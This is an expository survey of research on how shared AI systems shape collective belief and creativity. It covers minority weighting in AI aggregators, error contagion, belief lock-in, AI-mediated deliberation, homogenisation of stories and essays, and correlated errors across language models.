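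The remedy has milder effects when people rely less on AI, but whether it helps still depends on how segregated the society is. The next table keeps the training weight at 0.3 and *ρ* at 0.5, and reduces everyone's reliance to 0.1.

| Homophily | Majority's weight without AI | With the AI | Closer to 0.667? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.667 | 0.606 | No |
| 5 | 0.759 | 0.628 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.778 | 0.591 | Yes |
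| 20 | 0.788 | 0.530 | No |
| 50 | 0.795 | 0.439 | No |

In a well-mixed society there is nothing to correct, so the extra weight only adds a bias. At moderate homophily, it offsets the majority's advantage. In a very segregated society, the two groups hardly hear each other except through the AI, so its training weights determine almost everything, and a weight of 0.3 is far from fair. It is therefore easiest to overcorrect in the societies where a developer might feel the strongest need to intervene.

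For groups of these sizes that rely on the AI equally, a training weight above 0.8 on the majority always leaves people worse informed than they would be without AI, and the harm grows with homophily.

None of this settles how much weight a minority should have on questions of value. The fair weight in the model comes from assuming there is one true number and everyone's evidence about it is equally good. A dispute over whether to allow a religious symbol in schools has no such number, and there may be good reasons to protect a minority from being outvoted.

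### One global system or several specialised ones?

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global aggregator with several local ones, such as local newspapers or AI models for particular fields. They assume two topics, each of which only one group knows first-hand. If the topics were hospitals and farming, for example, everyone would ideally take their beliefs about hospitals from hospital workers and their beliefs about farming from farmers. The informed group should therefore have a weight of 1 on its own topic.

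They prove that specialised systems improve learning on both topics compared with having no aggregator, and that replacing them with one global system worsens learning on at least one topic. Here are the results for the two groups in the example. Reliance is 0.5 throughout, except that each group's reliance on the other group's specialised system is 0.25.

| | Majority's weight on its own topic | Minority's weight on its own topic |
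|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| One system, weighted by population | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Two specialised systems | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| One system that knows whom to trust on each topic | 0.93 | 0.79 |

The specialised systems do far better, especially for the minority. But this result assumes that each specialised system trains only on the group that knows its topic, and that the global system has to use the same training weights for both topics. With the same weights for both, the global system's two numbers always add up to 1, so whatever it gains on one topic it loses on the other.

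The last row drops the restriction, which the paper keeps. A single system that gives all its training weight to the informed group on each topic matches the specialised systems on one topic and does slightly better on the other. The advantage of several systems therefore comes from information about who is informed, which a single system could have too. A modern chatbot plausibly has some of this information, since most detailed writing about surgery comes from people who know surgery. It is less likely to have information about which of two neighbourhoods has first-hand experience of a local problem.

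The assumptions also exaggerate the harm from averaging everyone's beliefs. People who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero, and the global system averages in those zeros as if they were estimates. Real people who know nothing about farming mostly don't write about it.

Three competing general-purpose chatbots trained on much the same text would amount to three copies of the global aggregator, not three specialised systems in this sense. In the simulation by Bhatt and colleagues, three AI systems likewise did no better than one until a router sent people to the most reliable source. Variety in training data matters more here than the number of companies.

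### When do errors die out?

In the model with one AI aggregator, beliefs always settle down, and the only question is where. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask whether errors settle down at all. They track the average size of people's errors, *e*, and the size of the AI's error, *q*:

*e*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)[(1 − *μ*)*g* *e*(*t*) + *μ*(1 − *κ*)*q*(*t*)]

*q*(*t* + 1) = *γq*(*t*) + (1 − *γ*)*e*(*t*)

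People get a share *μ* of their information from the AI and the rest from each other. Talk between people multiplies errors by *g*, which exceeds 1 if, say, a platform promotes startling falsehoods over dull corrections. Filtering removes a share *κ* of the AI's errors before they reach anyone, and verification removes a share *δ* of the errors that do reach people. The AI then retrains on what people believe, keeping a share *γ* of its old error.

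Errors die out if

(1 − *δ*)[(1 − *μ*)*g* + *μ*(1 − *κ*)] < 1

and can grow without limit if the left-hand side is above 1. It works much like the reproduction number of a disease, which measures how many people each patient infects. The AI's retraining speed doesn't appear in it. Retraining more slowly changes how fast errors grow or shrink, but not which of the two they do.

Bos and Bosi conclude that a regulator has to require more filtering as people rely more on AI, but their formula doesn't support this. They prove it only for societies where errors would die out without AI, and there the formula gives a negative amount of filtering, so none is needed. Filtering matters only if errors already grow through human conversation, for example when conversation multiplies them by 1.5 and verification removes 20% of them. In that case, more AI use reduces the amount of filtering required.

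| Share of information from AI | Left-hand side, without filtering | Filtering needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | Nothing to filter |
| 10% | 1.16 | Even 100% isn't enough |
| 20% | 1.12 | 75% |
| 30% | 1.08 | 33% |
| 60% | 0.96 | None |

This happens because the model assumes that the AI, unlike other people, repeats the average error without multiplying it, so replacing gossip with a chatbot makes the system more stable. That could well be true of some rumours, but it would be false of an AI that exaggerates what it learns, which the equations don't allow for.

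A stronger reason for concern is that people may check information less when they use AI. If conversation multiplies errors by 1.2 and verification removes 20% of them, the net multiplier without AI is 0.96, so errors die out. They die out faster if people get 30% of their information from the AI, which lowers the multiplier to 0.91. But if using the AI also leads people to check so little that verification removes only 5% of errors, the multiplier rises to 1.08, and errors grow unless filtering removes at least 29% of the AI's mistakes.

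Bos and Bosi do include such an effect. In a later part of the paper, people choose how much effort to put into checking, and checking is more worthwhile when their contacts check too. Bos and Bosi assume that heavier AI use and worse AI errors make checking harder or less rewarding, so both reduce that effort. Le's model instead implies that people check more when the AI becomes less accurate. Both responses are plausible, since people may well check more when they notice the mistakes, and give up when mistakes are common but hard to spot.

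The shape of the network affects how long errors take to die out and whose errors matter, but not whether they die out. In the flu example, a round of conversation shrinks the difference between the two groups by 38% at a homophily of 5, but by only 12% at a homophily of 20. At the higher homophily, a false belief can last much longer in one group, and the AI keeps training on it in the meantime. In a network with a small core that everybody listens to, errors that start in the core have the most influence. Bos and Bosi argue that a regulator with a fixed budget should therefore concentrate on big platforms and widely followed accounts instead of spreading its effort evenly.

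All of this rests on a rough approximation. The model tracks the size of errors but not their direction, so if one person overestimates how long the flu lasts by two days and another underestimates it by two days, their errors don't cancel when they talk, as they would in DeGroot learning. The model therefore suits misconceptions that people share better than mistakes that vary from person to person.

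### Could everyone become confidently wrong?

According to the lock-in hypothesis, people and AI can reinforce each other's beliefs until a false one becomes almost impossible to dislodge. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines lock-in as a state in which a set of beliefs dominates and persists while the alternatives fade away.

In one model, users repeatedly measure an unknown quantity, with random errors, and tell an AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines their reports and announces the result, which the users combine with their own measurements. Each user mistakenly treats the AI as an independent source, although its answer is partly based on what that user told it. The user therefore counts the same evidence twice and reports greater confidence, which the AI passes on to everyone else.

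With *n* users, lock-in to a false value is certain if

*n* × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1,

where *λ*₁ is how much the AI trusts each user and *λ*₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means treating the other's belief as no less reliable than one's own. Below the threshold, everyone eventually learns the truth.

For example, 100 users and a trust of 0.11 in each direction give 1.21, just over the threshold. Reported confidence then grows by about 10% a step, which compounds to a factor of nearly 14,000 over 100 steps. The evidence grows much more slowly, since 100 measurements contain only 100 times as much information as one. The accumulated confidence soon becomes so large that new measurements have almost no effect, and the errors that happened to dominate early become permanent.

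Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, because slight trust is enough when there are many users. They also point out that trust in each person tends to fall as a group gets larger. For example, if the AI averages its users' confidence instead of adding it up, *λ*₁ is 1/*n* and the condition becomes *λ*₂ > 1. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Many people might reasonably do so with current models, but this is a much stronger condition than a trust of 0.11.

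The researchers then simulated the process in words. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, play 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, as well as an expert whom these people consulted. The expert's only source was these 100 people's opinions. Across four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale or the other. On one topic, they started evenly balanced, averaging near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was around 0.9.

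Under the formal model, combining balanced opinions should produce a consensus somewhere in the middle, so the drift to an extreme is somewhat unexpected. It probably comes from the way this language model summarises opinions or plays a person who defers to an expert. Real people might behave differently, and they also have other sources.

Qiu and colleagues studied actual use through WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with early versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the ideas in people's messages and measured how diverse those ideas were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If new versions learn from users and then influence them, diversity should start to fall faster whenever a new version arrives.

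| Test | Result on the main measure |
|---|---|
| Trend at three version updates | Turned downward at all three |
| Diversity over time, GPT-4 | Fell |
| Diversity over time, GPT-3.5 | Rose |
| The most active 1% of users, after updates | Fell, but not clearly (p = 0.07) |

The researchers repeated the test on the most active users, using five other ways to measure diversity or select the data. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

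The downward turns at updates suggest a feedback loop, since most other influences on what people write about change gradually. But a new version can also change what people use a chatbot for without any such loop. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and describe the evidence as early-stage. The data also show which ideas came up in messages, not what people believed, and someone who asks a chatbot to proofread ten essays about the same religion hasn't necessarily become more religious.

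The theory leaves out several things that work against lock-in, some of which the paper acknowledges. People check facts, and AI systems can learn from sources other than their users, as the mathematical results of 2026 show. Lock-in therefore seems most plausible for beliefs that neither people nor AI systems can easily test, such as political and moral views.

### Can a shared AI help groups understand each other?

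The averaging that can hide a minority's views can also bring them to people who would otherwise never have heard them. AI-mediated deliberation is meant to spread minority views in this way. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his work on public debate.

The system uses two language models. One reads the participants' opinions and writes candidate statements for the group, and the other predicts how strongly people would endorse each one. The participants criticise the result, and the system revises it. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that people in a large British study rated the system's statements above those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements, and that the system included dissenting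 views instead of simply siding with the majority.

If people were choosing between two statements, 50% would mean no preference, so the advantage is modest. It is still impressive, because a machine can do this for thousands of people at once and a human mediator can't. This kind of mediation also avoids part of the problem with training weights. A chatbot trained on the internet is influenced most by the people who write most, whereas the organisers here decide whom to invite and know who is taking part, so they can make sure each group is present in the right proportion.

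However, preference is an incomplete test, because a statement can be popular for being fair to everyone or for being too vague to offend anyone. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe objects that Habermas never argued that deliberation should aim at consensus, so a system designed to find the most widely acceptable statement may have the wrong goal. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of target, training data and method of combining opinions each build in an idea of what deliberation is for.

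Supporters have a reasonable answer to the first objection. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. On this view, a useful statement might identify one point on which the group agrees and another on which it disagrees, giving the group an agenda for its next meeting. An AI could also restate each person's opinion so that the others understand it better.

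Other methods don't look for a single statement. The online tool Pol.is has people vote on each other's comments and groups the voters by how they voted, so that everyone can see where the groups disagree. *Habermolt* reports that Fish and colleagues (2025) worked out how to choose a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. A minority that makes up a third of the population should then have its views represented by roughly a third of the statements. For disputes about values, a proportional set seems better than a weighted average, which might represent nobody's view.

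These methods all require people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so participation is limited by how much time people have. *Habermolt* explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would allow far more people to take part, and could include the views of those who never go to meetings. But people who send a representative don't hear the other side, which may be the most valuable part of deliberation in a segregated society.

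## Do people who share an AI produce more similar work?

A shared AI can make people's beliefs more similar, and it may do the same to their stories, essays and ideas. This fall in variety across different people's work is called homogenisation. It can happen even when AI improves every piece, because variety depends on how much the pieces differ from each other, not on how good each one is.

### How researchers measure similarity

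Most studies compare texts through embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often more than a thousand of them, that a language model assigns to a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity of *a* and *b* = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*).

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

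Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how much a story is about space and one for how much it is about family. Story A is (4, 3), story B is (3, 4) and story C is (0, 5). The similarity of A and B is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The similarity of A and C is 0.60, and that of B and C is 0.80. The diversity of the set is 1 minus the average of the three similarities, or 1 − 0.79 = 0.21. Now suppose C's author instead takes an idea from a chatbot and writes a story that is better but has the same embedding as A, (4, 3). The diversity of the set drops to 0.03.

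The numbers in a real embedding have no such simple meanings, and they reflect style as well as content. A high similarity score is evidence of homogenisation only if people doing the same task without AI score lower, because answers to the same question share a topic, some vocabulary and often a length, whoever writes them. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that AI answers to unrelated questions had a typical similarity of 0.11, while answers to the same question scored about 0.70 even when they expressed different ideas.

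### Why variety can rise before it falls

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, show how the diversity of a population's work depends on the share of people who use an AI, *x*:

*D*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)²*D*₀ + *x*²*D*₁ + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*D*₀₁.

*D*₀ is the average difference between two unaided texts, *D*₁ is the average difference between two AI-assisted texts, and *D*₀₁ is the average difference between an unaided text and an AI-assisted one. The formula weights each average by the chance of drawing that kind of pair at random.

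Suppose unaided writers spread evenly over 20 plots, so two writers picked at random have different plots 95% of the time. Writers who use the AI get better plots but spread evenly over only four, so two of them have different plots 75% of the time. Readers rate the unaided stories 5 out of 10 on average and the AI-assisted stories 6.

| Writers using the AI | Average rating | Chance that two stories differ, if the AI's plots are new | The same, if the AI's plots are among the usual 20 |
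|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 25% | 5.25 | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| 50% | 5.50 | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| 75% | 5.75 | 85.6% | 83.8% |
| 100% | 6.00 | 75.0% | 75.0% |

If the AI's plots are new, the first users add variety, which peaks when about one writer in six uses the AI. Variety then falls because users' stories increasingly resemble each other. A study of one writer working with the AI would correctly find a better and more unusual story, but it could not show the result in the last row.

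### What happened to stories and essays

The best-known experiment is in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, one could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea, and one could ask for up to five ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

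| Compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (suitability for the readers and for publication) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the rest of the group's stories, on a 0–100 scale | +0.87 | +0.72 |

Everyone took a short creativity test before writing. The people with the lowest scores gained the most from the AI. With five of its ideas, their stories were as good as those of the highest scorers, who gained almost nothing.

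The rise in similarity was statistically clear but small. Unaided stories scored about 90, so a rise of 0.87 is an increase of about 1%. Doshi and Hauser also describe it as 10.7% of the gap between the least and most typical unaided stories. Some later papers, including *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025), misreport this as a 10.7% rise in similarity, which is about eleven times the actual increase.

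The stories were probably more alike because the AI gave each writer an idea that was new to them but nearly the same as the ideas it gave the others. Stories by people with access to AI were about 5% closer to the AI's suggestions than unaided stories were. When Wan and Kalman gave GPT-4 one of the original prompts 30 times, the plots had an average similarity of 91.

Later experiments have mostly found a modest effect. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average as *d* = 0.334, meaning that AI use raised similarity by a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, then about 59% of the time a random AI-assisted text is more typical of its group than a random unaided text is of its own. The figure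 would be 50% if AI made no difference. Publication bias doesn't explain the result.

The effect was stronger in tasks that restrict the topic than in tests with almost no restrictions. This is plausible because a narrow task has fewer good answers, so the answers an AI gives most often make up a larger share of them. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the similarity persists after people stop using the AI and occurs outside the laboratory.

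The largest body of evidence from outside the laboratory comes from American college admissions. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants before and after ChatGPT's release. The wording became more varied, but the ideas became more alike, within each essay and between essays. Changes in who applied could explain part of this, but three controlled experiments found the same pattern when people used AI.

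Raters still judged the later essays more creative because of their varied wording, even when they considered many essays together. An admissions officer who reads hundreds of them may therefore not notice that the ideas have converged. The trend was strongest among applicants from minority groups, which is worrying because a personal statement is one of the few places where an applicant can describe an experience that the other applicants haven't had.

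Scientists could converge in the same way if they ask the same models what to study. Wenger and Kenett (2026) say in *Large language models are homogeneously creative* that earlier studies finding a narrowing, including some on generating research ideas, looked only at the effects of a single model. Nguyen and colleagues tested a simple version of the problem by asking people for creative scientific hypotheses, such as why the stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. Unaided people suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion. The AI repeatedly suggested dark matter, as a sheet, a living sheet and a living wave.

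As more people used the AI, the average quality of the hypotheses rose and their variety fell. Variety fell most when people copied the AI's answers. The participants were online workers. Scientists have stronger reasons to avoid a popular topic, since they get credit for being first, but they may also be more tempted to follow the AI if its suggestions are more likely to work.

### Would it help to use different systems?

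People who use models from different companies may still produce similar work, because different models often give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Similarity between answers from different models was nearly as high, at 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

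Schaeffer and colleagues object that these figures lack a proper baseline. Answers that express different ideas already score about 0.70 for similarity, so an average of 0.71 between two models needn't mean that their answers express the same idea. A smaller effect remains when compared with this baseline. Pairs of answers in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs expressing different ideas.

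One of the requests was for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues read the answers with the help of an AI and found that 90% of the original ones mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. In their own test of 15 other models, about 80% of the answers mentioned a river. These results contradict the description of two clusters, but they still suggest that the metaphors varied little.

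People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be imitating us. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this by collecting metaphors from online workers, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected AI had written most of the submissions.

The preprint *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compares 22 models with 102 people on three tests of verbal creativity, such as listing unusual uses for a fork or naming ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, reports that the models were at or slightly above the human average on most of the tests. But on every test, the models' answers were significantly more alike than people's. Models from the same company were especially similar, so Wenger and Kenett kept only one model from each of seven developers for their statistical tests.

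The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. The more recent models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested still mostly chose the river, which suggests the problem has not gone away. Wenger attributes it to developers training their models on roughly the same internet text, which would also limit what people gain by switching chatbots.

Making a model more random helps only a little. When Wenger and Kenett raised the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, the answers became more varied but soon turned into gibberish. Diversity scores based on embeddings can't distinguish a bold idea from nonsense, so a high score isn't always a good sign.

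Better instructions seem more promising, though there is little evidence that they make ideas more varied across answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to act as a poet known for startling images, the effective number of dimensions along which the answers varied rose from 44 to 120. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that prompts could make individual ideas more novel while different models' solutions stayed close together, mostly in digital technology.

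Combining models can still be useful. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), groups searched for a hidden word, and each player saw the best guess so far. Groups that mixed Google's Gemini 2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored an average of 73, compared with 65 and 64 for groups with only one of the models. Groups that mixed Gemini with people scored 88, so a human partner added far more useful variety than a second company's model did.

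### Varied suggestions

Wan and Kalman suspected that stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment became more similar because everyone was given ideas from the same few prompts. They had an AI invent ten personas with different backgrounds and tastes, then generated 30 plots in the style of each. One persona was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, whose plots included a floating hotel drifting into space.

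Plots by different personas had an average similarity of 83, compared with 87 for plots by the same persona and 91 for plots from the plain prompt. The personas may not explain the whole difference from the plain prompt, because they ran on a newer model and produced their plots in a single list, which probably discouraged repeats.

Wan and Kalman then repeated the writing experiment with these plots and analysed 97 stories. On Doshi and Hauser's measure, similarity was 0.49 points *lower* with one AI idea than without AI, and 0.36 points lower with up to five. Neither difference was statistically significant. A second analysis found significantly greater variety with one idea, but a more cautious version of that analysis did not.

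The sample was too small to show that personas increase variety. But the margin of error is about one point either way, so a rise in similarity as large as the one Doshi and Hauser found is unlikely with these plots.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a related remedy on a larger scale, using an AI that drew on five models and a pool of personas. It preserved more variety than a single model in most of their settings. In some settings, variety peaked when only part of the population used the AI, as in the example with new plots. Because the researchers changed the models and the personas together, the experiment can't show which change helped more.

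### What people do with a suggestion

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI*, tested whether rewarding originality would make people more selective about what they accept from an AI. They asked 200 people to write a story of 250–350 words. Half could use GPT-5 mini however they liked, but had to try it at least once. Within each half, some participants could earn a $2–7 bonus if their story was among the most original quarter, and the others could earn up to $2.50 for technical quality.

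Of the people with access to the AI, 91% asked it for a full draft at some point. Those drafts were very alike, and many opened with the narrator waking up. Among people whose bonus depended on originality, average similarity fell from 0.39 in the first drafts to 0.26 in the finished stories. Stories by people with the same bonus and no AI scored 0.22, so rewriting removed about three quarters of the excess similarity.

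The bonus for originality increased variety among people with AI and made no clear difference to people without it. The people who wanted to be original did not use the AI less. They sent it more requests but kept less of its text. Those who kept little of it wrote stories about as varied as unaided ones, while those who kept most of it wrote much more similar ones. (People chose for themselves how much to keep, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.)

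This is good evidence that homogenisation depends on how people use AI, but even with the bonus, AI-assisted stories remained more alike than unaided ones. By the end, the two sets were about equally varied in wording, and the remaining similarity was in style and structure, much as in the admissions essays.

Those essays are also hard to reconcile with the argument about incentives. Jo and Raghavan suggest that college applicants would work hard to stand out because so much depends on it. Moon and colleagues studied college applicants and found that their ideas converged anyway. Perhaps applicants care more about avoiding a bad essay than about writing an unusual one, or perhaps they can't see how similar the other essays are.

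Experience with AI may not keep people's work from becoming more similar either. People who kept most of the AI's text reported more experience with AI than people who kept little (2.5 against 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4). If experience makes people trust AI more, their work could become even more similar as they get used to it.

How varied the work is also depends on which part of it people do themselves. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories through a chain of planning, writing, reviewing and revising. Stories made entirely by AI were more creative and less varied than stories made entirely by people. When one person replaced the AI at a single step, variety was affected most if that step was planning or revising. Creativity ratings fell when the person revised the story but stayed at the AI's level when the person planned it.

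Nguyen and colleagues found more variety when the AI suggested ideas and people wrote the answer than when people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote. When people did the writing, hypotheses were more varied than without AI, and stories were only slightly less varied. This does not contradict Li's result for planning, which concerns the best use of one person when AI does everything else. In Nguyen's version, people chose among the ideas and also did all the writing.

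### People copy each other too

In the experiments so far, the people without AI worked alone. In ordinary life, people see and borrow from each other's work, so their work becomes somewhat similar even without AI.

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 844 volunteers. Participants saw example ideas for using an everyday object, such as a tyre or a shoe, and then added their own. Their ideas became examples for the next participants. Some chains contained only human ideas, and others also included a few or many from ChatGPT.

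Ashkinaze and colleagues found that ideas in the human-only chains became more alike over time. This didn't happen in chains with many AI ideas, which also had greater variety overall, whether or not participants knew which ideas came from AI. Chains with only a few AI ideas differed little or not at all from the human-only chains. The AI didn't make people's ideas more creative on average.

The AI examples probably introduced different ideas when participants had started to agree. Participants saw these examples without asking for them, and the examples didn't depend on what the group had already said. The benefit might shrink if most of the human examples also came from people who had consulted ChatGPT.

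*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with stories. It compared three networks, each a five-by-five grid of contributors: one of people, one of GPT-4o, and one of both. In each of 25 rounds, every contributor chose a story from a neighbouring position and elaborated on it. All the stories descended from one about a man called John, whose cat had been playing with his lost key.

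| Network | Average diversity | Change over the experiment | Average creativity rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.82 | – | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o only | 0.88 | −0.03 | 3.6 |
| People and GPT-4o | 0.86 | +0.10 | 2.3 |

GPT-4o's stories soon moved from John and his cat to the cosmos, which made the stories in its network varied at first and then repetitive. People kept John, the cat and the key to the end. The mixed network showed both tendencies, and by the final rounds its stories were the most varied of the three networks.

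The result is interesting but uncertain. The study apparently ran only one network of each kind, since the human-only condition had 625 contributions, the number that one network of 25 positions produces over 25 rounds. Its measure of diversity counted words, and the admissions essays show that wording can become more varied while ideas converge. Readers also rated the mixed network's stories far below GPT-4o's own.

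### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What people received | Comparison | Variety with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser | Ideas from the same few prompts | People working alone | Lower |
| Wan and Kalman | Ideas from ten personas | People working alone | No clear change |
| Jo and Raghavan | Whatever they asked for, usually a draft | People working alone | Lower, but less so with a reward for originality |
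| Ashkinaze and colleagues | AI ideas mixed with human ones | People seeing each other's ideas | Higher with many AI ideas |
| Shiiku and colleagues | Stories from AI or human neighbours | People seeing each other's stories | Higher (in wording) |

Different comparison groups explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Both studies that found more variety compared AI with people who were copying each other, and the AI supplied material from outside the group. The studies that found less variety compared it with people working alone, whose ideas were already independent. Both comparisons are valid, though the first is closer to a brainstorming meeting and the second to an exam.

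Among people who would otherwise work alone, whether sharing an AI makes their work more similar seems to depend on how varied its suggestions are and how much of them people keep. Everyday use probably does make work more similar, because most people type a plain request into one of a few popular systems. The loss of variety falls mainly on others, so few users will bother to invent ten personas to prevent it, though a developer could do so for all of them at once.

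### When does lost variety matter?

Variety is most valuable when many people are searching for something and only the best result counts. Suppose 20 research groups each try a different approach to a problem, and each approach has a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Now suppose an AI recommends four approaches that each have a 20% chance of working, and the groups divide themselves among those. Every group has doubled its chance of success, but the chance that anyone succeeds has fallen to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Each of the four approaches would need a 41% chance of working for the field to do as well as before. If failures are quick and cheap, the groups can go back to the neglected approaches and the loss is only a delay, but the loss is much more serious if each attempt takes ten years.

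Variety also matters when someone has to choose among the results, as an admissions officer or a publisher does. A thousand essays with the same idea do little to help the officer choose, just as polished cover letters do little to help an employer.

Losing variety does no harm when a question has one right answer and people already know it, as with the spelling of "necessary". While people are still looking for the answer, some variety helps, but more isn't always better. In Li and colleagues' word-guessing game, 86% of the guesses in a game were different words when one person played all the rounds, compared with 58% in mixed groups and 37% in AI-only groups. The mixed groups scored highest and the AI-only groups lowest.

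Similarity also does little harm when each text has a different audience. A best man's speech may resemble thousands of others written with the same chatbot, but the guests at that wedding hear only one of them.

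## What happens when everyone's adviser gives the same answer?

Similar advice can do harm that similar wedding speeches don't, because advice can be wrong, and many people's advisers can be wrong at the same time. Correlated errors are mistakes that tend to occur together because the people or systems making them rely on the same source.

Suppose 1,000 people each get advice that is right 90% of the time. If their advisers are independent, about 100 people get a wrong answer, with a standard deviation of 9.5, and a wrong majority is practically impossible. If they all share one adviser, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 10% chance that everybody does. The average is 100 wrong answers either way, so a study of one person with one adviser would give the same result in both cases.

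Most real cases lie in between. If *n* people each have a chance *p* of being wrong, and *r* is the correlation between any two advisers' errors, the variance of the number of people who are wrong is

*n* · *p*(1 − *p*) · [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

The standard deviation is its square root. Dividing *n* by the expression in square brackets gives the number of independent advisers whose average would be equally reliable.

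| Correlation | People wrong, out of 1,000 | Equivalent number of independent advisers | Chance that a second adviser is wrong if the first is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 ± 9.5 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 100 ± 31 | 91 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 100 ± 95 | 10 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 100 ± 165 | 3.3 | 37% |
| 1 | 100 ± 300 | 1 | 100% |

When the correlation between advisers' errors is 0.3, a thousand advisers provide about as much information as three independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent advisers can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 3.3 here. For example, suppose each adviser is wrong 10% of the time, and all of them share a source on 30% of questions and judge independently on the rest. The majority is then wrong 3% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a majority of three independent advisers.

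Correlated errors do the same harm on average as independent ones if the harm from each wrong answer doesn't depend on how many other people are wrong. Correlation matters when total harm grows faster than the number of errors, as when a hospital that can treat 130 poisoned people receives 1,000. It also matters when people rely on each other to notice mistakes.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

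Asking a second chatbot is useful only if it tends to be right when the first is wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while picking wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

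Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but they may share more of those that remain. Shared mistakes also affect how well one AI can check another. When Kim and colleagues had a model grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

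Random guessing underestimates how often people would independently choose the same wrong answer, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and two strangers may fall for the same trick question. But shared mistakes have the same consequences whatever their cause. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On seven of those questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same one of nine wrong answers.

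A newer paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), tested models' legal knowledge. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models made independent errors and were each right 75% of the time, their majority would be right 98% of the time.

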